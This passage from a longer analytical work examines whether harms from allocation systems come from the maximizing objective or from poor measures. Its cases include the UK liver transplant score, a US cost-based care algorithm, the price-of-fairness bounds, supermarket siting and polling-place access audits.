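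## Is the fault in the objective or in what it measures? Evidence from health care

The patient group that objected to the UK's liver score in 2015 complained mainly that it would measure the benefit of a transplant badly. Someone who believes in maximizing total benefit can agree with that. When an allocation system harms people, supporters of that objective usually suspect that the score measures the wrong thing, and they want to fix it. Critics of the objective expect the harm to continue even with a better score, because they think it comes from adding up gains and giving the resource to whoever would increase the total most.

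One way to tell whether the objective or the measure is at fault in a given case is to imagine that the planner keeps the same rule but has a perfect measure. If people who went without would now be served, bad measurement was harming them. If they would still go without, the objective is responsible, and whether anyone should correct the result is a moral question. Health agencies and researchers have sometimes come fairly close to running this experiment by changing a measure, keeping the rule and looking at who moved up in priority.

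### How the liver score works

Before 2018, donor livers went to UK transplant centers by geographic zone, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024). In 2013 a working group began looking for a national system that would minimize deaths on the waiting list and maximize survival from the day a patient joins the list. A year later, the group recommended ranking patients by benefit, according to NHS Blood and Transplant.

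The result was the Transplant Benefit Score, which subtracts one prediction from another. Let $S_T(t)$ be the chance that a patient is alive $t$ days after receiving the liver on offer, and $S_L(t)$ the chance that the same patient is alive after $t$ days on the list without a transplant. Five years is 1,826 days, so

$$\text{score} = \int_0^{1826} S_T(t)\,dt \;-\; \int_0^{1826} S_L(t)\,dt$$

Each integral is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next five years. A patient who would die immediately without the liver, and would certainly survive five years with it, scores 1,826. The computer calculates both predictions from 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood test results, and six about the donor.

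Headcount does not affect how this score ranks patients. A liver usually goes to one person, so nobody loses it because many others would each gain a little. A patient with the rarest disease in the country would rank first if her predicted gain were the largest. Patients miss out on a liver because their predicted gain is small, unlike the hamlet, which lost its site because few people live there.

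### What the five-year limit leaves out

In 2024, researchers tested how the score treats age, using the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. All of them were ill enough to join the waiting list. The older and younger patients were equally ill, with a median of 56 on the UK's severity scale, but their scores were far apart:

| Median prediction | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
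|---|---|---|
| Days alive in the next five years, without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Days alive in the next five years, with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the first row. With a transplant, the age groups differ by only 26 days, because most recipients of any age survive five years and the score doesn't count survival beyond that. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, although its designers justified it as a way to account for survival after a transplant.

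Counting only the first five years leaves out the decades that a young patient may gain. Suppose that after five years, a transplant adds another 8 years for a typical older patient and another 18 for a typical younger one (both figures are invented). With the table's predictions for the first five years, the older patient gains 3.7 years within the limit and 11.7 in total, while the younger patient gains 1.9 within it and 19.9 in total. The younger patient gains more in total whenever their later gain exceeds the older patient's by more than about 1.7 years, which seems a small difference for people a generation apart.

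The limit also makes it hard for young patients to move up the list, since they can raise their score only by getting sicker. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not reach the top of the list however ill they were. The Edinburgh data suggest that this is slightly too strong. Many younger patients needed a severity above 60, which counts as highly urgent, before an offer became likely, while some older patients were likely to get an offer with a severity below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list.

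Younger patients are not a small group. NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians used patient records to update the score, and a quarter of the patients without cancer were 44 or younger, according to its 2021 methods paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The designers chose five years because their follow-up data went no further, so a maximizer can fairly call this a fault in the measure.

### The case for treating the older patient first

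The official defense of the score is that it saves lives. Olive McGowan, the chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, said in BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* that the service must prevent deaths on the waiting list and transplant "those who are most in need". By that standard the five-year limit does little harm, because someone who can expect to live nine months without a transplant needs one more urgently than someone who can expect to live more than two years.

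But need is a different goal from benefit. The British Liver Trust, a charity that helped the NHS consult patients in 2025, explained that a scheme could prioritise the sickest patients, those who would live longest after a transplant, or those who would gain the most extra life. It pointed out that each goal would select a different person. McGowan defended a score designed around extra life by saying that it identifies the sickest patients. If the NHS wants to put the sickest first, the limit is barely a fault, and the score's name is misleading.

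Someone maximizing life-years over whole lifetimes has another reason to treat the older patient first. The score measures the benefit of a transplant now over no transplant ever, but for most patients the alternative is a transplant later. In the example above, suppose the older patient will die before another liver arrives. Giving this liver to the younger patient gains 19.9 years, while giving it to the older patient gains 11.7, plus the younger patient's 19.9 if a later liver reaches her in time. Treating the older patient first gains more if the younger patient's chance of a later liver is above about 41% (8.2 ÷ 19.9). This calculation ignores the harm of waiting and whoever else might have used the later liver, but it explains why putting urgent cases first can be compatible with maximizing life-years.

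The argument fails if the younger patient's turn never comes. New patients keep joining the list, and those with higher scores go ahead of her. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. BBC News reported that the gap had grown to 156 days by 2023. The surgeon Nigel Heaton said that his younger patients deteriorate while they wait, making a successful transplant less likely, and that some die.

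NHS Blood and Transplant published its latest monitoring figures in October 2025. They count patients who died on the list or left it because they had become too ill:

| Died or became too ill | Before the scheme | Since the scheme began |
|---|---|---|
| Within one year of joining the list | 10% to 11% | 6% to 12% |
| Within two years of joining the list | 12% to 14% | 9% to 14% |

Each range covers several yearly groups of patients. The best years under the scheme are clearly better than before, and the worst are about the same, in a period that included the pandemic. One-year survival after a transplant didn't change significantly. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) interpret the early evidence as showing a net benefit. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement came from sharing livers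 nationally, which would have helped under other scores too.

These figures can't show whether the younger patients' complaint is justified, because someone who spends three years too ill to work and then gets a liver counts as a success in both rows.

### Why the score passed over cancer patients

The fault affecting patients with liver cancer had a different cause. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, reported that adding cancer to a patient's record, with everything else unchanged, implausibly raised the patient's predicted survival on the waiting list, which lowered the predicted benefit of a transplant. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a pause during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score, although they made up about 18% of the adults joining the list for a planned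 transplant.

The score used separate models for patients with and without cancer. According to the 2021 methods paper, the cancer model drew on only 660 patients, compared with 3,859 for the other model. Few patients of either kind were still waiting after two years, so the later part of a five-year prediction was based on very little data. The predictions also changed a great deal depending on which year of registrations the statisticians started from.

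Waiting-list records can mislead even when there are plenty of them. Doctors tend to transplant the sickest patients first, so the long waits in the records come disproportionately from patients who were well enough to wait. The statisticians knew this and gave extra weight to patients who resembled those who had left the list for a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues compare the cancer result with an older model that predicted fewer complications from pneumonia in people with asthma. That pattern was real, but only because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care.

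Since November 2019, a second working group had been looking into the small number of offers to cancer patients. It ran 14 simulations, more than doubled the number of cancer patients in the data, and used other registries to fill in survival beyond two years. The new version took effect on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant also stopped considering whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. Both changes altered the predictions but not the ranking rule.

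American data suggest that an accurate measure would not put cancer patients level with everyone else. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* (Goudsmit, Tushuizen and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many years of life patients gained in the five years after a transplant. Among patients with moderately poor liver function, those whose cancer had met the usual size limits from the start gained 1.60 years and those without cancer gained 1.07. But most cancer patients had much healthier livers at transplant. Across all recipients, the average gain was 1.19 years for cancer patients who had met the size limits from the start and 2.30 years for patients without cancer.

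Correcting the model should therefore move cancer patients up the ranking but still leave many of them below patients with failing livers. That remaining disadvantage comes from ranking by benefit. A five-year limit applies here too, so a longer horizon might change the size of the disadvantage.

### How small groups lose inside the measure

A group's size has no effect on who gets a particular liver, but it matters when statisticians build the score. They choose the model that fits best across all the patients in the data. This is itself an aggregate objective, so errors about a few patients hardly affect the fit.

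The 2022 update made this worse in one respect. The working group decided to keep a factor only if it was statistically significant, meaning that its apparent effect was unlikely to be chance. This rule can exclude a real risk factor from the score because few patients have it. Suppose 800 patients in the data died or became too ill for a transplant. By a standard approximation, a trait shared by half the patients would pass a 10% significance test if it appeared to raise the risk by 12%, while a trait found in 2% of patients would have to appear to raise it by 51%.

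People with rare illnesses also end up in broad categories. In the updated data, 399 of the 6,467 patients without cancer were classed as having "other liver disease". The prediction for a patient in that category reflects the average of many conditions, adjusted for her blood tests and other details. Collecting more data helps, but there will never be much data on a disease with five patients a year. This is bad measurement, as the defenders of totals say, but adding up caused it, as their critics say.

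### What the 2025 review recommended

NHS Blood and Transplant commissioned a review of the whole scheme in 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organizations, asked that the review consider benefits beyond five years and include quality of life. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and is typically diagnosed in a person's twenties or thirties. One contributing patient described an itch so severe that sleep was almost impossible. Ending the itch would add nothing to a patient's score, because the score counts only days of life.

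PSC Support's *NLOS* described the draft recommendations that September. The review proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life, and extra points for some diagnoses. It also said that the score should stop using age as an unadjusted factor, and that patients should immediately be able to appeal against their priority. The existing appeals panel decides only who joins the list.

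Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the 2023 letter about cancer patients. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked most patients by the Transplant Benefit Score, which included age as an input.

The review went further than repairing a measure, because moving from benefit to need would change the objective. That change alone might do little for younger patients. The present score already tracks need closely, and it predicts that younger patients can survive much longer without a transplant. They would gain more from the recommendation on age, since the two age groups in Edinburgh had the same median severity.

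If age does predict an earlier death, leaving it out would make the score less accurate, and some older patients might die as a result. Narayanan and colleagues would rather collect better data, or add a constraint on how transplants are spread across age groups. A constraint might be the more honest choice if the NHS has decided that young patients deserve more livers than they would get under an accurate prediction of need.

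### Cost as a proxy for need

The best evidence for defenders of objectives based on totals comes from the United States, where many health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. To choose patients, some used the software mentioned earlier, which ranked people by predicted medical costs and recommended too few Black patients.

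*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost roughly $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because Black patients received less care. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

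The researchers then ran something close to the thought experiment at the start of this section, training new models on the same patients and varying only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The whole difference came from the choice of measure, since the number of places and the rule of taking the highest scores first stayed the same.

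The software's maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the maker's parent company, demanding that it stop using the software unless it could show that the results weren't discriminatory. A 2024 federal rule required health providers receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools.

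Even the better score doesn't measure benefit directly. An extra nurse may not be able to help a patient with six chronic illnesses, but might keep a patient with two out of the hospital. Still, the case is weak evidence against maximizing totals, because most of the harm could be removed while still ranking patients. Black patients made up 12% of the records, but their disadvantage came from a gap in spending that would have skewed the software's results at any group size.

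### Hospital relief by revenue

In April 2020 the US health department began distributing a relief fund that Congress had created for hospitals and other providers hit by the pandemic. The department divided the first $50 billion roughly in proportion to each provider's patient revenue, because it wanted to pay quickly and already had much of the data. Most providers received about 2% of a year's revenue.

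Revenue depends on prices as well as on the amount of care. Private insurers usually pay hospitals much more than Medicare or Medicaid, the main public programs, for the same treatment. If two hospitals have the same number of beds and COVID patients, but one earns $200 million a year and the other $100 million, the formula gives them $4 million and $2 million. KFF, a health research organization, found a gap of about this size in 2020. The tenth of hospitals that relied most on private insurance received $44,321 per bed, while the tenth that relied least on it received $20,710.

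The department based later payments on other measures. It sent money to hospitals with many COVID admissions, to rural hospitals, and to safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients. In a round that began in 2021, it covered a larger share of losses for small providers than for big ones.

The department split a sum of money in proportion to revenue. It wasn't maximizing anything, so this case isn't evidence against maximizing. Revenue was a reasonable measure if the aim was to replace income from cancelled operations, since hospitals with higher prices lost more when they cancelled, but it was a poor one for directing money to the hospitals with the most COVID patients or the least cash. As with the liver score, judging how bad the measure was requires first deciding what the money was for.

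### Which harms a better measure would remove

The cases sort as follows, with the county's hamlet for comparison:

| Who loses | Main cause | Size of the group | Effect of a better measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger liver patients | Horizon: the score stops at five years | Large: a quarter of patients without cancer were 44 or younger | Many would move up, and older patients would wait longer |
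| Liver patients with cancer | Missing data: few cancer patients, and few long waits | Fairly large: about 18% of adults joining the list | They would move up, but many would still gain less than others |
| Liver patients with rare illnesses | Missing data, made worse by summation when statisticians fit the model | Small | Some improvement, limited by how few patients there are |
| Patients with severe symptoms but a low risk of death | Proxy: days of life stand in for well-being | Varies by disease | They would move up if the score counted symptoms |
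| Black patients in the US care program | Proxy: cost stands in for need | 12% of the hospital's records | Most of the bias would go |
| Hospitals with low revenue | Proxy: revenue stands in for need | Large | Most of the gap would go, if need was the aim |
| The hamlet | Summation | 3% of residents | It would get a site only if the long trip is more than 12.3 times as bad as the short one |

This evidence favors those who defend maximizing totals. Most of the harm in the health cases began with a poor measure, and most of the groups were not small enough for their size to explain how they were treated.

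But these are also the cases in which an outsider can most easily prove a fault, because researchers can compare predicted costs with illness, or predicted survival with common sense. When a planner measures everything correctly and a small group still loses, there is no measurement error to find. The patient who needs a clinic's whole $100,000 budget, for example, loses to ten others even if the clinic knows exactly what each would gain. A list of exposed errors will therefore tend to understate how often summation is the cause.

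Allocation rules can also disadvantage a small group without using a score. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children in the UK had been waiting five times longer than adults for a heart. When a donor was 16 or older, the rules put children behind adults. On 2 December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give children much higher priority for these hearts from the following week.

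Better measurement can also put some patients at a new disadvantage. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues imagine two patients who are both twice as likely as average to reject a new liver, one because of an unfavorable immune system and the other because they probably won't take the necessary medication. A more accurate benefit score would lower the priority of both. In a survey of 172 UK adults, 91.9% of those asked about a prediction unrelated to behavior accepted giving a patient lower priority because of it, compared with 69.8% of those asked about a prediction that the patient would not take medication. The researchers see no ethically relevant difference between the two kinds of prediction, but a patient wrongly predicted to skip medication might disagree.

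Lifetime benefit would be the obvious replacement for the five-year score, but it would put many older patients at a disadvantage however accurately the NHS measured it. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any adjustment in favor of one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group". An adjustment that corrects a bad measure should raise total benefit, so it is consistent with maximizing it. Protecting people who lose under an accurate measure lowers the total, and the loss falls on those who would otherwise have received the livers.

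## How much do others lose when the worst-served are protected?

That loss varies widely. In the county, giving the hamlet a site raises total travel by 85%, from 6,000 person-miles to 11,100. In models of several hundred American cities, plans that protect people who live far from a supermarket add less than 10 meters to the average walk.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measure the loss as a share of the best possible total:

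$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{best possible total} - \text{total under the fair plan}}{\text{best possible total}}$$

If the best plan would give patients 1,000 extra years of life and the fair plan would give them 900, the price is 10%.

The price of fairness formula uses benefits, but travel is a burden, so the analyst has to choose a starting point and measure the travel saved from there. Suppose the county already has its site in West. A second site in East saves 11,100 person-miles and one in the hamlet saves 6,000, so the price of fairness for choosing the hamlet is 46% (5,100 ÷ 11,100). The same 5,100 person-miles are also the 85% increase in total travel, so anyone who quotes a price of fairness should say what it is a percentage of.

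### How high the price can go

Bertsimas and colleagues worked out the highest possible price for two rules. Proportional fairness picks the plan with the largest product of everyone's benefits. Max-min fairness looks at what each party could get if the planner served it alone, and gives every party the largest share of that amount that all of them can have at once. It then improves the outcome of anyone who can gain without taking from someone worse off. With $n$ parties, the limits are

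$$\text{proportional: } \; 1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n} - 1}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{max-min: } \; 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$$

With ten parties, proportional fairness keeps at least (2√10 − 1) ÷ 10, or 53%, of the highest possible total. Max-min fairness keeps at least 40 ÷ 121, or 33%.

| Parties | Highest price, proportional fairness | Highest price, max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
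| 10 | 46.8% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 96.1% |

One of the paper's examples, a communication network, reaches the limit on losses from max-min fairness. The network has five cables laid end to end, each with one unit of capacity. Five customers each need a different cable, and four long-distance customers need all five. If the planner ignores the long-distance customers, the others get one unit each, for a total of 5. Max-min fairness gives all nine customers a fifth of a unit, for a total of 1.8, which is 64% below the maximum. The loss is so large because each unit for a long-distance customer uses capacity on five cables. Proportional fairness takes this into account by giving the long-distance customers a ninth of a unit each, which reduces the loss to 36%.

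The limits depend on two main assumptions. First, the set of possible outcomes must be convex, meaning that the planner can also reach any mixture of two outcomes, perhaps by splitting the resource or drawing lots. (The set must also be compact, a technical condition that ensures a best plan exists.) Second, every party must have the same maximum benefit. Analysts can often arrange this by rescaling, but *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) points out that rescaling is inappropriate when the units are meaningful, such as years of life. After rescaling, one patient's maximum gain of one year would count the same as another's maximum gain of twenty.

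Neither assumption holds in the county, because East could save more than the hamlet and a building can't be in two places. Bertsimas and colleagues show that when a planner can't mix outcomes, the share of total benefit lost to max-min fairness can approach 100%, even with two parties. In their example, either party can have everything, or the two can share and each get almost nothing.

If the county's second site were a van that split its time equally between East and the hamlet, it would save 5,550 person-miles in East and 3,000 in the hamlet. The loss in total person-miles saved would fall from 46% to 23%, below the limit of about 32% that their formula for unequal parties gives in this case.

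*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* lowers some of the limits on the total loss from proportional fairness, though for ten parties only from 46.8% to 46.7%. More usefully, it shows that this loss can be highest when one party could gain a great deal and all the others very little.

### New supermarkets in American cities

The worst case is a poor guide to how much others usually lose. Horton and colleagues measured this loss in models of the 500 largest US cities. They kept every existing supermarket open, added one, five or ten more, and calculated how far residents of each census block would have to walk. They compared the p-median plan, which has the shortest average walk, with the plan that has the best Kolm-Pollak score at an inequality aversion of −1. They also tried the p-centdian mixture, which puts a weight of 10% on the longest walk and 90% on the mean.

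These are the average changes from the p-median plan:

| New stores | Kolm-Pollak: mean walk | Kolm-Pollak: longest walk | Mixture: mean walk | Mixture: longest walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.6 m | −319 m | +26.8 m | −723 m |
| 5 | +5.3 m | −376 m | +33.2 m | −1,188 m |
| 10 | +3.1 m | −429 m | +26.8 m | −1,226 m |

The averages cover the 348 cities for which a laptop could solve every version of the mixture. This excludes the biggest cities, including New York and Los Angeles, but a computing cluster solved the other models for all 500 cities. In the full set, too, the Kolm-Pollak plans kept the average walk close to the shortest possible, while plans that minimized only the longest walk had a much longer average walk.

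The average resident loses very little. In Santa Rosa, California, the best Kolm-Pollak score with ten new stores was about 1,274 meters, so another 3 meters would be roughly a quarter of 1%. The mixture cut the longest walk by two to three times as much as the Kolm-Pollak plan did, but added three to nine times as much to the mean, so a planner could reasonably prefer either. Putting less weight on the longest walk would also have kept the mixture's mean closer to the lowest possible.

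The benefit is harder to judge, because the longest walk in a city may affect only one census block with a few dozen residents. Shortening it doesn't necessarily help a small group that lives elsewhere or is scattered across the city, such as wheelchair users. Suppose that under the p-median plan 20 people walk 4,000 meters and a neighborhood of 300 walks 2,000. Another plan might cut the longest walk to 3,600 meters but lengthen the neighborhood's to 2,300. To find out whether small groups gained, researchers would have to calculate each group's average walk.

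### Early voting in Gwinnett County

Horton and colleagues also chose early-voting sites for Gwinnett County, in suburban Atlanta. They ran the model once for each number of sites from 12 to 30. The sites came from a list of 157 buildings, 12 of which had hosted early voting in 2020 or 2022. Every plan had to keep at least ten of those 12, because moving a polling place can reduce turnout.

The buildings included 77 churches and five fire stations. Early voting lasts many days and can disrupt their normal work, so the researchers gave each one a penalty in meters. In the run with 20 sites, the penalty was about 41 meters, and the model was supposed to pick a church only if doing so improved the Kolm-Pollak score by at least that much.

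| Sites | Score without churches or fire stations | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,954 m | 4,896 m (uses 2) | 4,926 m (uses 1) |
| 20 | 3,524 m | 3,197 m (uses 8) | 3,263 m (uses 2) |
| 30 | 3,036 m | 2,541 m (uses 15) | 2,620 m (uses 5) |

With 20 sites, the penalty reduced the number of churches and fire stations used from eight to two and made the score only 2% worse. In the other runs, the score worsened by about 5% at most. These figures measure the effect of avoiding churches and fire stations, not how much others lose when the worst-served are protected. Measuring that loss would require solving the p-median model for the same buildings and comparing the average trips.

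Advocacy groups used the model before the 2024 presidential election to look for early-voting sites in a Georgia county. They included churches and fire stations as options, but wanted one selected only if it would make a large difference to voters' access. *Geographic Access to Polling* (Skipper, 2025) describes a similar study of early voting in DeKalb County, Georgia, and notes that the method can also assess an existing set of sites. An advocacy group can therefore compare a county's plan with the best one available, although it can't make the county adopt that plan.

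### Why protection cost so little in the cities

Cities usually have many plans that are almost equally good. In a dense neighborhood, moving a store by a few blocks makes some walks longer and others shorter, so the average hardly changes. The planner can therefore choose a plan that helps people at the edge of the city and keeps the average nearly optimal. Gwinnett County had similar flexibility, since a good plan was possible without most of the churches.

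Keeping the existing supermarkets open also helped, because nobody's walk could get longer. The extra 3 to 10 meters is therefore a missed improvement, which people tend to mind less than losing a store they already use.

The loss to others was also smaller when there were more new stores. The Kolm-Pollak plan added 9.6 meters to the average walk with one new store and 3.1 meters with ten. A planner with one store has to choose between a crowded neighborhood and a remote one, as the county does with its second site. With ten stores, the planner can put one in a remote neighborhood and still put nine in crowded ones. In the county, a third site would eliminate the loss to others, apart from the $600,000.

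Other voters may lose nothing when the worst-served are protected, compared with the plan their city has now. When Horton and colleagues relocated the polling places of five cities, the Kolm-Pollak score improved by more than a mile in each. Bagwe, Margitic and Stashko (2026), in *Polling Place Location and the Costs of Voting*, found that some precincts could raise turnout considerably by choosing a different existing building. The price of fairness is measured against the best possible plan, which voters in these places don't have. A fairer plan could shorten trips for both remote and typical voters.

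### When protection is expensive

Protecting the worst-served people greatly reduces the total benefit when they need far more of the resource than others do for the same gain. In the earlier clinic example, spending the whole $100,000 on one patient gains five healthy years instead of ten, a loss of 50%. If the treatment cost $1 million and the clinic had that much, the same money could treat 100 others, and the loss would be 95%.

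A planner can limit the loss to others by deciding in advance how much of the resource to set aside. If returns diminish, setting aside 10% of the resource removes at most 10% of the benefit to others, because the planner gives up the least productive uses first. The UK's 10% reserve of donor livers should therefore reduce the total benefit to patients on the main list by no more than about a tenth, while the patients who receive the reserved livers gain.

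A rule that requires equal results has no such limit. Suppose a program has 1,000 places for two groups of equal size. Because the planner has good data on one group and poor data on the other, 80% of the places given to the well-documented group reach someone who needs help, compared with 2% for the other group. (These figures are invented.)

| Rule | Places for the well-documented group | Places for the other group | People helped | Price |
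|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help as many people as possible | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | None |
| Max-min fairness | 24 | 976 | 39 | 95% |
| Proportional fairness | 500 | 500 | 410 | 49% |

Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that with two groups of equal size and an accurately calibrated predictor, their proportional rule never reduces the total number of people helped by more than 50%. They also propose a rule that compares the number of people helped in each group with the number the planner could have helped by giving that group every place. With $m$ groups, this rule helps at least $1/m$ as many people as the best possible allocation. In this example it also gives each group 500 places. Collecting better data on the neglected group would work better than any of these rules, since it would reduce the loss and help more of the group's members.

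Distance can also be a poor measure of what others lose. Bagwe and colleagues found that one more mile to the polling place reduces the chance of voting in person by 1 to 3 percentage points, and that the effect is two to three times larger for people who live closest. Suppose every county resident is a voter and each mile reduces the chance by 2 points. A 3-mile trip would stop 222 people in East from voting in person, and a 20-mile trip would stop 120 in the hamlet. East's loss would be even larger if people who live next to a polling place react more strongly to the first few miles.

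That is evidence against giving the hamlet the site if the county only wants the highest turnout. It also conflicts with the Kolm-Pollak assumption that each extra mile is worse than the last, at least for turnout. But some of the people who stayed away would vote by mail, as Bagwe and colleagues observed, and applying their estimate to a 20-mile trip is a large extrapolation.

### When max-min rules lose little

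Max-min fairness can reduce total benefit very little in large systems if people's needs vary at random. In *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, Glazner and Leshem (2026) study a planner who gives out indivisible goods, where each person's benefit from each good is drawn independently from the same distribution. They prove that if extremely large benefits are rare enough, the fraction of total benefit lost to max-min fairness approaches zero as the numbers of people and goods grow together.

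Suppose 1,000 people share 1,000 goods, and each person's benefit from each good is a random number between 0 and 1. With so many goods, the planner can almost certainly find something that suits each person. By the paper's formula, the worst-off person gets a benefit of about 0.993. No plan could be expected to give people more than 0.999 on average, so max-min fairness lowers the average benefit by at most about 0.6%.

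The loss shrinks much more slowly when benefits have no upper limit. With exponentially distributed benefits, the worst-off of 1,000 people gets about 5.0, while the average under the plan that maximizes it could be as high as 7.5. Protecting the worst-off could therefore lower the average by as much as a third.

Glazner and Leshem also show that the loss from protecting the worst-served approaches zero when a fixed number of people share more and more goods, because the planner can give each good to whoever values it most and everyone still ends up with a similar total. This supports the maximizers' argument that losses even out over many decisions, but only if everyone's benefits come from the same distribution, which is not true of the hamlet.

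Real systems fall between these extremes. According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, Dickerson and colleagues showed in 2014 that fairness reduces total benefit only slightly in the standard model of kidney exchange, where patients swap incompatible donors. In a 2022 study of US heart transplants, Hasankhani and Khademi found that proportional fairness reduced total benefit less than max-min fairness did, as the theory predicts.

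### An experiment for rural counties

We can't infer from the supermarket results how much others would lose from protecting the worst-served in a place like the county, which has two sites and one remote settlement. Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment in a few hundred sparsely populated counties, using road distances and each county's actual number of clinics or polling places. Keeping existing sites open may explain much of why others lost so little in the cities, so researchers should solve every case twice, once with existing sites fixed and once with all sites free to move.

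For each county, a study could compare the p-median plan with two alternatives, a plan that caps trips at 10 miles and the Kolm-Pollak plan, with each extra mile counted as worse by the same percentage everywhere. It would need to report the average trip for every small settlement, the overall mean, the longest trip, and the number of people who would travel farther than they do now. A van or one more site would also be worth testing, since either could cost less than moving a building away from a larger town.

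Extra travel would be a weak objection to protecting remote settlements if it added only 1% or 2% to the total in most counties. If increases near 85% were common, county boards would often have to choose between a remote settlement and a larger town, or pay for another site. The increase probably depends on how many sites a county has, because in the cities the average resident's loss was two-thirds smaller with ten new stores than with one.

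## Which groups are counted, and can an audit see them? Evidence from polling places

A researcher who lists the average trip to the polls for every settlement in a county will find a neglected hamlet if the list includes it. Studies of American polling places more often group voters by race, which some states record on their public voter rolls. Grouping by race can reveal a disadvantage that a list of settlements would miss, but it can also hide a hamlet's long trips within a racial group's average.

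### Trips to the polls in Florida and North Carolina

*Measuring and mitigating voting access disparities* matched the voter rolls of Florida and North Carolina to the polling places of the November 2020 election. The rolls give an address, a precinct and a race for about 15.1 million people in Florida and 7.3 million in North Carolina. The study converted the addresses to map coordinates and measured the straight-line distance from each voter's home to the polling place for their precinct. It also counted how many voters shared each polling place, as a rough guide to waiting times, but this count ignores how many machines each site has.

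In Florida, white voters had the longest average trip, at 1.26 miles, compared with 0.89 for Hispanic voters and 0.87 for Black voters. In North Carolina, American Indian voters travelled farthest, averaging 1.97 miles compared with 1.58 for all voters. Because they make up about 0.7% of registered voters, adding a mile to each of their trips would raise the state's average by about 37 feet.

A mile in a city may mean a walk or a bus ride, while in the country it is usually a short drive. The researchers therefore adjusted the distances in two ways. The first adjustment divides a voter's distance to the polls by the distance to the nearest school or library. The second divides it by the voter's median distance to the other voters in the precinct, which is small where people live close together. These are the results for four groups in North Carolina:

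| Measure | American Indian | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles to the polls, mean | 1.97 | 1.69 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| Relative to nearest school or library, mean | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.95 | 1.82 |
| Relative to nearest school or library, median | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Relative to other voters in the precinct, mean | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 1.21 |
| Voters sharing the polling place, mean | 2,751 | 3,503 | 3,581 | 4,204 |

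American Indian voters travelled the most miles but had the shortest trips of any group after adjustment for voter density. On the measure that divides distance to the polls by distance to a school or library, they did badly by the mean and well by the median. A few very high ratios can raise a mean a lot. A voter who lives 0.1 miles from a library and 1 mile from the polls has a ratio of 10, as does one who lives 2 miles from a library and 20 miles from the polls.

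The school and library adjustment assumes that everyone lives within reasonable reach of these buildings. If the hamlet's children go to school in East, its residents have a ratio of 20 ÷ 20 = 1, the same as people in town whose polling place is as close as their nearest school. The researchers acknowledge that the adjustment can hide a disadvantage when people live far from both their polling place and the nearest school or library.

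Adjusting for density assumes that people who live far apart are used to long trips and can manage them. The ratio also depends on where officials draw the precinct lines. If the hamlet shares a precinct with East, most of the precinct's voters live 20 miles from the hamlet, and the ratio is 1 again. If the hamlet is its own precinct and its residents typically live a quarter of a mile apart, the ratio is 80. The measure can mislead in cities too, because people in a large apartment building live so close together that even a short walk to the polls produces a high ratio.

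The researchers prefer the median of the school and library measure, but say they can't determine from the numbers which adjustment is right. Plain distance seems a better starting point for an audit, because the adjusted figures measure whether a trip is unusual for the area, and a 20-mile trip can be usual there but still impossible for someone without a car.

### Voters who dropped out of the data

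The mapping software located about 91% of voters' addresses in each state and about 85% of the polling places. Measuring a trip requires both locations, so the analysis covered 11.8 million voters in Florida and 5.3 million in North Carolina. It excluded more than a fifth of voters in Florida and more than a quarter in North Carolina.

In North Carolina, the software failed to locate the homes of 14% of American Indian voters, compared with 9% of white voters. It also failed to locate the polling places of 29% of American Indian voters, compared with 22% of white voters. If the two failures were unrelated, about 61% of American Indian voters and 71% of white voters would have stayed in the data.

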